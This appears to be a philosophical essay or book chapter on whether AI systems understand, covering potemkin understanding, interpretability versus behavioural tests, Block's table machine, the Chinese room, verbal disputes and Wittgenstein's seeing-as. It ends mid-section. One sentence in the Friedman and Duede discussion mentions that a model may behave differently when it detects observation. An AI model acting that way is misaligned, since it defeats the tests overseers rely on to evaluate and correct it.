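An ability covers far more cases than anyone can test. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam can still test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one good question will expose it.

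They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as a valid use of the concept (1) or an invalid one (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if, for every interpretation f that a human might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

In other words, no human could answer all the questions in S correctly and still have the concept wrong. A language model might, because it may misunderstand the concept in ways that humans don't. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

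Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. When the models had to produce or edit an example, 40 percent of their answers were wrong. When they had to classify examples, about 28 percent were wrong (the reported failure rate was 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1). GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce one, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme.

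Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models were consistently wrong or inconsistent by asking each one for an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, asking it to classify what it had written. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, the average was 0.22. Models differed widely. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. In a further test, models graded their own answers to questions they had generated from a general-knowledge benchmark. They failed in 31 percent of the gradings, or 0.62 on the same kind of scale. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because the test doesn't count cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake.

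All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates can't be used to judge the systems of late 2026. A correct definition also counts as a keystone only if people who can give it can use the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues support this assumption with examples of mistakes that people would not make, rather than with human scores on the same tasks. But many psychology students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss a case of it. For concepts like that, a model that did the same would have failed in a human way. Models did only modestly better on later tasks when the test also required several correct classifications, which suggests that their failures are not entirely due to definitions being a weak test.

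Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, but they looked only at outputs. A model could instead have a single representation of rhyme that it uses well when judging poems and badly when writing them. Telling these possibilities apart would take probes and interventions like those described in earlier sections. The paper's formal argument also gives a reason to do that work, because which questions make a fair exam depends on how the system taking it is likely to go wrong.

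### Behaviour before probes

Friedman and Duede draw nearly the opposite lesson and want researchers to start with behaviour. Their main example is the search for beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that an internal state is a belief if it is generally accurate, coheres with the model's other such states, occurs across subjects, and guides the output. Friedman and Duede point out that mere acceptance, like a lawyer's acceptance of a client's story, can meet much the same conditions. They therefore want behavioural tests that vary the stakes and the evidence.

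They find a precedent in a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field, which they alter when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish hunt that such broad signals usually come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

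Internal evidence can also be ambiguous until we know what behaviour it belongs to. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, a feature for the planned rhyme, such as "hat", is active before Claude writes the line, but the rejected "cat" still influences the line. Another philosopher, Williams, took this influence as a sign that the model is not committed to its plan in the way that human intention requires. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible human planners also keep a backup plan. Seeing what the model does when its first plan becomes impossible would help decide between these readings.

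For a language model, they propose varying at least four things: its training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They accept that interpretability is worth pursuing, but not that it is the largest part of the answer. Their argument counts against using probes alone on a fixed set of sentences, but much less against running the same probe while the stakes and evidence change, which would combine both methods. They also mention that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching. In that case, more behavioural tests may only show how the model behaves in tests.

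### The same behaviour from different internals

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behaving intelligently is not enough to be intelligent. Programmers store every sensible hour-long conversation in the machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. The list of conversations would be impossibly large. If the judge made 20 remarks and chose each from only 1,000 possibilities, there would be 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible conversations. But if the machine existed, it would talk as sensibly as a person for the whole hour. Block thought that it would still have no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

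Someone who takes understanding to be an ability can reply that the machine fails after an hour, when a person could go on. Block can extend the table to cover a lifetime, since human lives are finite too. Wittgenstein suggests another reply when he says that the use of a word is clear only in normal cases, and that we become less certain what to say as cases become more abnormal. We judge people by samples of what they do because nobody who talks sensibly for an hour is in fact reading from such a table. If a machine did, we would have no settled use of "understand" for it, and our reluctance to apply the word would not show that it had always referred to an inner mechanism.

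*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two real networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the colour of that point, so the finished picture shows the network's response to every input on the grid. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a set of fifteen, with no particular goal. Kumar and colleagues made the other by taking the same architecture with random weights and training it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull.

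Each neuron also gives one value per point, so Kumar and colleagues could display what it computes as a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final layer. Varying single weights in the bred network made the mouth open and close or the skull wink. In the trained network, it distorted the picture in ways that had no such meaning. To check whether a different description of the trained network would reveal a similar order, they tried another set of directions for the activations and varied the weights along random directions, but the difference between the networks remained.

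Kumar and colleagues say that the bred network understands the skull's symmetry and that the other network is an "imposter". If understanding is a grasp of connections, their claim is plausible, because the bred network uses the same information for both sides and the other stores each side separately. If understanding is an ability, neither network understands symmetry, because each can only colour one skull. Varying a weight tests a slightly different network, not what the original can do with a new input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the same gap in general terms, noting that two representations can agree on everything observed and still respond differently to an intervention.

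### Whether internals matter in themselves

Kumar and colleagues ask why anyone should care how the skull is represented if every point in the picture is right. They answer that a system with well-organised internals should learn new things more easily and better handle cases that its training hardly covered. A network that represents faces as symmetric already has part of what it needs to draw a different face. On this view, internals matter because they predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

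They give the example of GPT-3, released in 2020, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but answered 10 each time it was asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got such questions right, but its correct answers don't show whether it had acquired one procedure for adding things or had merely learned more cases separately. Asking about animals can no longer distinguish these possibilities, and the right test may involve some object that no researcher has thought of. Examining the model's internals could show which possibility is correct.

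The modular addition case shows that such predictions can succeed. Someone who could read the weights while the circuit was forming would have had better grounds for expecting the later improvement than someone who had only the test scores. This is compatible with treating internals as symptoms, since a symptom can also help predict an illness before it appears.

A thought experiment can show whether someone values internals for more than the predictions they support. Suppose a system used a gigantic table and was guaranteed to answer correctly in every situation it could ever meet, including when it had to learn something new. The doctor who wants to know whether to trust a diagnosis would have no reason left to look inside. Block would still deny that the system understood. He can point out that we ordinarily distinguish a student who works out an answer from one who copies it, even when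 both are right. A defender of the ability view can reply that we do so because the copier will usually fail the next question, and that the guarantee removes that reason. No experiment on the system could settle their disagreement, since they already agree about what it does and how.

### A counterexample without an explanation

In July 2026 Claude Fable, an AI system made by Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. At each point, a number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space nearby. If this number is the same everywhere and not zero, the map never crushes the space around a point, and the conjecture held that another polynomial map would then always undo it. Fable's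 map has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. The points are

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2),

and all three go to (−1/4, 0, 0). The last coordinate of the map, for example, is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At the second point this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as it should. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof checker. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

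Checking the formula does not explain why it works. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calculates that for a map of this degree, 1,299 coefficients of the determinant might have to vanish at once, and considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. He then gives an explanation that others had worked out after the discovery. Take a linear polynomial L and a quadratic polynomial Q, and multiply them to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, L₁L₂L₃, so it comes from three different pairs:

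(L₁, L₂L₃), (L₂, L₁L₃) and (L₃, L₁L₂).

Multiplication therefore merges three inputs into one output. If L and Q have no root in common and their scale is fixed, a small change to the pair always changes the product, so the map never merges points that are close together. Restricting this map to a suitable three-dimensional space gives Fable's formula, up to a change of variables. Surprisingly, the restricted set of pairs can be straightened into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

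We cannot tell from the formula alone whether Fable understood why the conjecture fails. Fable might have used the idea of multiplying polynomials, or it might have searched very cleverly among formulas without any such idea. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* suggests a mixture of learned intuition and extensive search. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* also attributes the difficulty to finding a way through an enormous number of possible maps, but noted in the week of the announcement that the prompts and the model's output were not public. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI supplied no explanation. They offer one for the combinations of variables in the formula, but leave explaining the coefficients as an open problem.

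On the ability view, finding the counterexample demonstrates an ability that no mathematician had shown in 87 years, but understanding why the conjecture fails involves further abilities. One could ask the system which parts of the formula are essential, whether products of polynomials of other degrees give more counterexamples, and why the construction fails in two dimensions. Good answers would count as understanding by the standards mathematicians apply to one another. Someone who thinks understanding requires a grasp of connections would also ask whether the model internally used the idea of multiplication when it found the map, or produced that explanation only when asked.

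Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, as saying of mathematicians' work, "What we are producing is human understanding." Thurston compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. By this standard, the achievement was incomplete until people understood why the formula worked. Mathematicians reached that understanding quickly, although Fortune (2026) described them as left to watch AI reach places where the human mind cannot follow. Tao posted his explanation the day after the announcement, having used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of his calculations.

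## When the disagreement is only about the word

Ned Block and a defender of the ability view could agree on everything else about a machine that looks up its replies in a table and still disagree about whether it understands. Rudolf Carnap and David Chalmers offer ways to tell whether people who disagree like this have anything left to find out.

### Choosing a framework

Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, discusses disputes over whether such things as numbers exist. To talk about a new kind of thing, people need new expressions and rules for using them, which he calls a linguistic framework. Within the framework for numbers, they can ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, and the rules determine the answer. Within the framework for everyday objects, they can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, and answer by looking. Carnap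 calls these *internal* questions. Whether numbers or material objects are real at all is an *external* question, about the framework as a whole. Carnap thinks that nobody has given external questions a clear factual meaning, and that people can only make a practical decision about whether to use the framework.

Facts can guide a choice of words without settling it. Physicists describe positions in space with real numbers, although every measurement gives a fraction. Using only fractions would not conflict with any observation, but ordinary geometry would no longer work, because a square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √2, which is not a fraction. For Carnap, the success of a way of speaking is a reason to adopt it, but not evidence that the things spoken of are real. Success also comes in degrees, whereas the question of whether those things are real seems to have only a yes or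 no answer.

Carnap's distinction extends easily to machine understanding, though he did not discuss it. Suppose researchers adopt the rule that a network understands a task if one general mechanism produces its answers. Whether a particular network understands addition modulo 113 is then an internal question, which they can answer by intervening on the network. They cannot use measurements made under the rule to settle whether having such a mechanism is *really* understanding, because that question is about whether to adopt the rule.

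Whether "Does this network understand?" is an internal question depends on what counts as a framework. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses Matti Eklund's reading, on which a framework is a natural language such as English. On that reading, anyone who asks the question in English is asking an internal question. This fits the view that "understand" has a definite meaning that researchers only need to apply, provided the rules of English are definite enough to cover neural networks. Stokhof's examples of criteria that shift between practices suggest that they may not be.

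### Banning the word

Chalmers proposes a practical test, which he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute was at least partly about facts. If there is none, it was wholly verbal, with an exception for very basic concepts.

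Roughly, one disagreement is part of another if settling the first, either way, would also settle the second. Two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can stop using that word and still disagree about whether he used the knife. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet have much more trouble finding something they still disagree about once they stop using the word "planet".

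Suppose Ruth thinks the network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock understands this kind of addition, and Omar thinks it does not. They agree on every weight, every activation, the result of every intervention and the answers to all 12,769 sums. They then try to state their disagreement without using "understand", "grasp" or "comprehend". Omar says the network could not add on a 100-hour clock, and Ruth agrees. He says it merely follows a rule. Ruth asks what "merely" rules out, and he answers that the network cannot state the rule or defend it. She agrees with that too. If she agrees with every claim he offers in place of the word, they disagree only about whether to call what the network does "understanding".

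But Omar and Ruth may also disagree about something they did not measure. Omar might expect the network to take as long as a new one to learn a 109-hour clock, while Ruth expects its circuit to give it a head start. They can test this by training the network on the new clock. If a head start would persuade Omar that the original network understood, and the lack of one would persuade Ruth that it did not, their dispute was partly about this prediction.

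In Chalmers's variant for questions of the form "What is X?", the word gets a different subscript for each side's definition. Ruth and Omar could use understanding₁ for a grasp of connections, understanding₂ for an ability and understanding₃ for a state that requires experience. The table applies these senses to the addition network.

| Sense | What it leads one to expect | What an experiment could reach | What is left over |
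|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grasp of connections | One mechanism serves many sums, so damaging it spoils many answers | Which mechanism the network uses, and which sums depend on it | Whether using the connections is enough, or explaining them is also required |
| 2. Ability | Correct answers to sums outside the training data | Accuracy on unseen sums, and on other clocks | How wide the range of circumstances has to be |
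| 3. Experience | Nothing definite about answers or circuits without a theory of consciousness | Whether the network has the properties that a given theory requires | Whether the theory is right, and whether the network has any experience |

For the first two senses, the remaining question is where to draw the boundary of a word. Experience is harder, and it is one of the exceptions to Chalmers's test. If two people disagree about whether mice are conscious and we ban the word "conscious", they will just disagree about whether mice "have experiences". If we ban that phrase too, they may have no words left to express their disagreement. Chalmers thinks that they still disagree about a fact, and that they have reached a concept too basic to explain in other terms. He calls such concepts *bedrock*, and considers the moral "ought" another likely case. Daniel Dennett argued that once we know what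 a creature can discriminate and report, and how it can think about its own thoughts, any further question about its consciousness is empty. So people also disagree about whether the last cell of the table contains a question of fact.

Ruth and Omar might agree that the addition network has no experience but still argue about whether understanding requires consciousness. With the subscripts, they have very little left to argue about, because both can say that the network has understanding₁ and lacks understanding₃.

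### A chatbot that passes every test

Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) argue in *Do Zombies Understand?* that much of the debate about language models is over whether understanding requires subjective experience. They imagine a chatbot, Z, which runs on ordinary hardware and only performs mathematical operations on its input. Anyone can inspect its code, training data and weights. Z does at least as well as people on every existing or future language test, apparently without any subjective experience. It is modelled on the philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without experience.

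Readers who say that Z understands are using what Goldstein and Stanovsky call *functional understanding*, which means performing a task at least as well as a human expert. Those who say it does not are using *conscious understanding*, which also requires subjective experience. People who adopt the first definition will look for harder tests, while those who adopt the second will study which physical processes accompany consciousness.

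Goldstein and Stanovsky recall that chess served as a test of machine understanding for nearly 50 years. When programs surpassed the best players, researchers moved on to Go, where the same thing happened. By the functional definition, those programs understand chess and Go. But this history also suggests that researchers never used "understanding" to mean only expert performance. They may have expected chess to require a more general ability and then discovered that it did not.

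The two definitions also leave out people who would want to know how Z works before answering. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z cannot be using a memorised table, which would eventually fail because Z's hardware is finite and the number of meaningful texts is infinite. But Z, like Block's machine, would only need a table large enough for a human lifetime. So someone who believes that understanding means grasping connections can refuse to answer yes or no even if they aren't concerned about consciousness.

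Others may object that Z is impossible because nothing could perform so well without being conscious. They predict that any system without experience will fail some test that people pass. They therefore disagree with the rest about more than a definition, though testing their prediction would require an independent way of telling which systems are conscious.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, is the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. As Kim describes it in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, a person in a room receives Chinese symbols and follows a rulebook for choosing which symbols to send back. People outside cannot tell the replies from a native speaker's, but the person in the room does not understand any Chinese. Since that person is running a program, Searle concluded that no system understands just by running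 one.

According to the *systems reply* to Searle, the person is one part of a system that includes the rulebook, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work mentally. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still not know what any of the symbols meant. His critics replied that a second system could exist inside one person's head.

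Both sides of the Chinese room dispute agree about the symbols, the rules and the replies, so it is a good candidate for Chalmers's test. If understanding is an ability, the room has it, because the story stipulates that the room can converse in Chinese. If understanding is a grasp of connections, the story has too little detail to decide, because the rulebook might be a list of unrelated entries or might encode how mountains, rivers and rain are related. Searle's argument is strongest if understanding requires experience, because readers imagine themselves in the room and realise that the symbols would mean nothing to them. Goldstein and Stanovsky quote his later statement that the argument shows a program to be insufficient "for consciousness or intentionality". Intentionality is the property of being about something, so the second part of his conclusion concerns whether the system's states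 represent anything.

Kim thinks the Chinese room argument owes much of its appeal to an outdated picture of machines. In the room, someone else wrote the rules, the symbols for "mountain" and "river" have no systematic relationship, and the person has no idea what kind of question the symbols express. Modern networks learn their rules in training, and their activations encode many relations between things. Kim therefore divides understanding into three dimensions: capturing the structure of the world, having some access to one's own internal states, and having experience. He scores the room near zero on the first two and high on experience, because a conscious person is inside. The last score is odd, since the person has experiences but not the experience of understanding Chinese, which was Searle's point. Kim grants that these changes do not refute Searle, whose conclusion covers every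 program, including those that training produces.

### Doing without the word

Some writers would rather replace "understanding" with more precise terms. *Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates four claims that people may have in mind:

- The model's weights encode an algorithm that represents the thing in question.
- They encode a general reasoning ability that can model many unrelated things.
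- That ability includes a distinction between the model's picture of the world and the world itself.
- It includes slow, explicit reasoning of the kind people use on hard problems.

The post calls the first claim obviously true, the second likely, and the other two not yet true, though it says its account of what people mean is a guess. The verdict on explicit reasoning is out of date, since developers now train models to work through problems step by step before answering. New models could overturn that verdict, so the claim was never only about the word. The post accepts that evidence could in principle resolve these disputes once people separate the claims.

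Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) make a similar diagnosis in *The Singleton Fallacy*, their name for the assumption that understanding is one uniform thing that a system either has or lacks. Their simplest example is the word "door". A person might use it correctly in sentences, point to a door, or realise that someone carrying a heavy box and calling "Door!" wants help. Someone who answers "Yes, it is" to that call knows what doors are but has missed the request. Sahlgren and Carlsson suggest saying which kind of understanding one means. Text is enough for learning structural knowledge of language, but the ability to act also requires motor skills. They do take a side, though, since they see no theoretical reason why structural knowledge should not count as "real" understanding.

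van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, keep the word but drop the question of whether the understanding is real. People cannot observe one another's mental states. They attribute understanding because it lets them predict behaviour without knowing the complicated processes that produce it. van Dijk and colleagues ask when it would be reasonable to attribute understanding to a language model for the same purpose. Their answer makes the choice of words depend partly on evidence, because attributing understanding to a model could lead to bad predictions.

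### Five positions, and where they conflict

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, compares five views from the literature and looks for a test that would separate them. He distinguishes *inferential* semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to one another, from *referential* semantics, which concerns how they relate to things. Knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle is part of inferential semantics, while connecting the word "car" to cars is part of referential semantics.

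| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | no | no |
| Inference only | yes | no |
| Reference through structure | yes | yes, because the model's internal states are arranged like the things they stand for |
| Reference through history | yes | yes, because the model belongs to a chain of communication going back to those things |
| Chatbots only | yes | only for models that have learned from feedback in conversation |

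Søgaard suspects that people who say language models have only syntax largely agree with people who say they have only inferential semantics. The models are good at drawing inferences from text, including new text, and they don't have room to memorise all their training data. Anyone who denies that they have inferential semantics would have to call this ability syntactic. Søgaard suggests checking whether a model has a broad internal map of how concepts are related. He admits the result could be hard to classify, because a model that distinguishes nouns from verbs looks much like one that distinguishes things from processes.

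Researchers still have more to learn about whether models have reference through structure. In a language model, each word corresponds to a point in a space, and related words tend to be close together. The points for English and German words often form similar patterns, so researchers can rotate one set until it roughly matches the other, without using any translations, and "dog" ends up near "Hund". Similar methods can match words to images. Søgaard argues that this would not work if models had learned only how words in a text relate to one another.

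Someone who accepts "inference only" can reply that the method connects words to other words or to images, but never to an actual dog. Søgaard anticipates this and claims only *weak* reference, meaning reference to some representation of the world. An experiment can show how well the patterns match and whether the model relies on them. If both sides accept the results and still argue about whether weak reference should be called "reference", they disagree only about the word.

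A different problem with the "chatbots only" view is that it lets identical models differ in understanding. Suppose a language model is already so good at conversation that further training changes none of its parameters. The resulting chatbot is identical to the original, but on this view only the chatbot understands what its words refer to. Copies of the two would also differ in understanding because of where they came from. Søgaard finds this absurd, but his opponents could accept it, since a perfect forgery also differs from a genuine banknote only in its history. No test of the models could settle this disagreement, because the models are identical.

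A theory based only on history, meaning where a model's words came from, also seems incomplete. Søgaard imagines two models that complete "Benny slams the ____" with "door". Both learned from the same text, but one relies on the word "slams" and the other on "Benny". An intervention could reveal this difference, but under the theory it could not be evidence that one model understands "door" better. Søgaard favours a sixth position, on which both structure and history contribute to reference.

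### Whether understanding is like water

Calling a dispute merely verbal amounts to declaring it over, as Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*. Doing so by mistake could therefore end useful research. One reason to worry is that people can use a word for something long before they know what it is. In 1700, before anyone knew that water was H₂O, two people might have agreed on everything they could measure about some other clear liquid and still disagreed about whether it was water, and one of them would have been wrong. "Understanding" might similarly name a kind of state whose nature nobody has discovered yet.

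If so, Ruth and Omar have overlooked an important source of evidence. They know everything about the addition network but not what happens inside people who understand addition. If human understanding turned out to depend on one kind of mechanism, they could check whether the network has it too.

Finding out what understanding really is would settle a dispute over the word only if there is a single kind to find and both sides intend the word to pick it out. There may not be a single kind. "Jade", for example, turned out to cover two different minerals. The two sides may also use the word differently. Chalmers gives the example of Ishmael in *Moby-Dick*, who knows that whales have lungs and warm blood but insists that they are fish. He and Linnaeus need not disagree about any animal, because Ishmael uses "fish" for creatures that look and live alike and Linnaeus uses it for a biological group.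 Some people say they care what something really is, not about the word. Chalmers replies that they would do better to say what they want it to explain. A mechanism that explains why people can apply a rule to new cases is an important discovery whether or not everyone calls it understanding.

### Quine's objection

W. V. Quine attacked Carnap's distinction between questions of fact and questions of language. Ancient writers used "atom" for something that could not be divided. When physicists split the atom, they could have concluded that they had been wrong about atoms, or that the word had changed its meaning. On Quine's view, there need not be a fact about which conclusion is correct, because people revise their beliefs and their uses of words together. If interpretability researchers came to define understanding by the presence of certain circuits, it could be just as hard to say whether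 they had discovered something about understanding or changed the word's meaning.

Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, reports that philosophers widely regard Carnap's distinction as refuted, largely because of Quine, but argues that Quine's criticisms leave its central points intact. Chalmers thinks his own test does not need the sharp line Quine rejected. Someone can doubt that any sentence, even "Vixens are female foxes", is true purely because of what its words mean, and still recognise that two particular people are arguing only about how to use a word. Quine's objection has more force in complicated cases. Omar's use of "understand" may be tied to many beliefs about minds, learning and explanation, so banning the word would also remove part of a theory. Anyone applying the test might then have to ban one word after another, with no obvious place to stop.

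### What people expect of something that understands

Anyone who says that something understands is also predicting what it will do. *Playing With AI* (2026) asks whether language models can play Zork, a text adventure from 1977, as flexibly as the game demands, or whether they lack "genuine understanding" because they have learned shortcuts. In this sense, a system that understands should cope when its shortcuts no longer work. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe cases where superficial changes to a task's wording make a model's performance collapse. Anyone who had said the model understood the task would have been wrong about what it would do.

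This is a good argument against declaring the dispute verbal at the outset. People who disagree about understanding often have different expectations about new cases, and they might never have compared them if someone had told them to stop arguing. But Chalmers can accept this, because his test is meant to bring out such expectations. Once the parties have stated and checked them, the argument gives no reason to think they still disagree about any facts.

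Ruth and Omar may still find it difficult to agree on what the checks show. Millière and Buckner point out that a model can succeed for the wrong reasons or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers' often unstated assumptions about meaning and representation influence which results they treat as relevant. Ruth and Omar may therefore need to agree beforehand which failures would count against the network.

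### Excluding models by definition

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, examines the argument that language models cannot take part in language because they have no communicative intentions. The argument rests on Paul Grice's theory of meaning. Someone who shouts "Fire!" intends people to believe that there is a fire, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because they recognise it. If using language requires such layers of intention, models do not use it, and nothing they produce could show otherwise. Leighton says that theories with such requirements exclude models "by definitional fiat". He thinks that requiring causal contact with the world or a biological function, as some other theories do, has much the same effect. He doubts that Grice's condition holds even for people. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" is communicating, but probably doesn't intend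 anyone to recognise an intention.

Leighton nevertheless refuses to call the debate merely verbal, because he thinks each requirement is useful for some purpose. Grice's layers of intention help explain hints, indirect requests and deception, but it is a mistake to make them a condition for all language. Leighton would ask whether any added requirement "earns its keep" for a stated aim, a question that can have a wrong answer. We can explain how a traveller uses a model's advice and corrects its errors without supposing that the model has intentions. But that explanation isn't enough to decide who is responsible for bad advice. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms, as a model does when it corrects a mistake, from owning them, which means treating one's claims as commitments one can be held to. He thinks models do only the first.

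A follower of Grice could accuse Leighton of counting models as speakers by definition. Leighton starts from the claim that language consists of coordinating, drawing inferences and correcting errors, and models do all three. He says that the rival theories already accept this common core and only add to it. But someone can accept that people do these things with language and still deny that doing them is enough to count as a speaker.

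### Choosing a vocabulary

Even if choosing a word is a practical decision, the choice can be a bad one. Carnap's standards are efficiency, fruitfulness and simplicity, which can conflict. Using a single word for every kind of understanding is simple, but it hides the differences between the people at the door in Sahlgren and Carlsson's example. Chalmers adds that some words attract attention and respect, so deciding what they ought to mean can be a substantive question. He mentions "meaning" in philosophy, and "understanding" surely has a similar effect.

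The doctor in Queloz and Beckmann's example needs a vocabulary that helps her predict how a model will handle unfamiliar patients. She can sensibly treat understanding as an ability, and use evidence about the model's internals for cases that tests cannot cover. An engineer trying to correct the model's errors will learn more from the name of a faulty circuit than from hearing that the model does not understand the disease. Neither vocabulary is much use to someone who wants to know whether the model can suffer, and who has to ask directly whether it has experiences.

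When a writer chooses a word for one of these purposes, readers can easily take it as serving another. A researcher may write that a model understands a disease, meaning that its features for the symptoms activate its feature for the cause. A doctor may read this as a reason to trust the model with her patients. It would serve her better if the researcher described the features and reported how often the model's diagnoses were right.

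## What philosophers mean by seeing-as

Two people can agree about every line in a drawing and still see it differently. Philosophers call this *seeing-as*, which means seeing an object under one of several possible interpretations. It is relevant to understanding because a person can know all the facts about a drawing yet be unable to see it in a certain way.

Most of the discussion starts from Part II, section xi, of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, which he wrote between 1946 and 1949. The editors of the fourth edition renamed Part II "Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment" and warn that it is a work in progress. Nobody finished arranging the remarks in section xi, which is one reason interpreters disagree about them.

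### The duck-rabbit

The duck-rabbit is a simple drawing of an animal's head with two long shapes on the left. People can see the shapes as the bill of a duck facing left or as the ears of a rabbit facing right, but not as both at once. According to the Psychonomic Society's *When too much inhibition freezes ducks and bunnies into their perceptual place*, the psychologist Joseph Jastrow brought the drawing to his colleagues' attention in 1899 to show that what people see depends partly on the viewer.

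Suppose a woman has only ever seen the rabbit in the drawing. If someone asks her what it is, she will say "a rabbit", not "I'm seeing it as a rabbit", just as nobody at dinner says "I'm seeing this as a fork". When she first sees the duck, she may exclaim that the picture is completely different, although she can see that no line has moved. Wittgenstein describes the same kind of experience in someone who suddenly notices that one face resembles another: "I see that it has not changed; and yet I see it differently." He calls this *noticing an aspect*, where an aspect is what changes when a thing looks different though nothing in it has changed.

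If the woman copied the drawing exactly before and after the change, her two copies would be identical, so they could not show the change. To explain what happened, she would have to point to pictures of rabbits and then to pictures of ducks. Wittgenstein concludes that she has noticed a relation between the drawing and other things, rather than a property of the drawing such as its colour or shape.

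*On the Paradox of Gestalt Switches* (Eilan, 2013) discusses another of Wittgenstein's remarks, that in such a switch "nothing, and yet everything has changed". One way to remove the apparent contradiction is to distinguish two uses of "see". In the first, people see what they could describe or copy, and this stays the same. In the second, they see a likeness, and this changes from a likeness to rabbits to a likeness to ducks. Someone could copy two faces accurately without seeing the likeness between them.

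Noticing an aspect differs from both interpreting and misperceiving. If the woman were only interpreting the drawing, she would see the same thing throughout and think something new about it. But an interpretation is a hypothesis that may be false, and she is not guessing which animal the drawing really shows. To show how she differs from someone who misperceives, Dinishak, in *Embracing the In-Betweenness of Aspect-Perception's Normative and Evaluative Dimensions*, compares her with a man who mistakes a bird for a plane. He says "It's a plane", and only other people would say that he sees the bird *as* a plane.

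Wittgenstein calls the experience of seeing-as "half visual experience, half thought". Dinishak, in *Köhler, Wittgenstein, and the Live Bonds of Dynamical Reality*, uses this description to argue against insisting that it must be either visual experience or thought. Seeing a cloud as a hand is like imagining, since the cloud is not a hand, but unlike imagining, it requires open eyes.

### Dawning and the will

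Wittgenstein distinguishes the *dawning* of an aspect from its *continuous seeing*. A woman who has seen the duck-rabbit drawing as a rabbit for years has seen that aspect continuously, and the duck dawns on her when she suddenly notices it. A dawning does not last. A man may marvel for a minute at how much a boy looks like his father and then stop noticing, although neither face has changed.

Seeing an aspect also depends partly on the will. It makes sense to tell someone to see the drawing as a duck, but not to tell her to see a leaf as green. She may try and fail, or an aspect may strike her when she has not tried. The drawing also limits which aspects she can see. Dinishak suggests that we would believe someone who claimed to see the duck-rabbit as a skunk only if he could say which parts of the drawing matched which parts of a skunk.

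Eilan doubts that the contrast with colour is so sharp. If the surrounding colours make a green patch look grey, it makes sense to ask a viewer to try to see it as green. She thinks the important difference is that when people succeed in seeing a colour or a shape, part of the explanation is that the object has it, whereas seeing an aspect needs another type of explanation.

### Aspects that have to be learned

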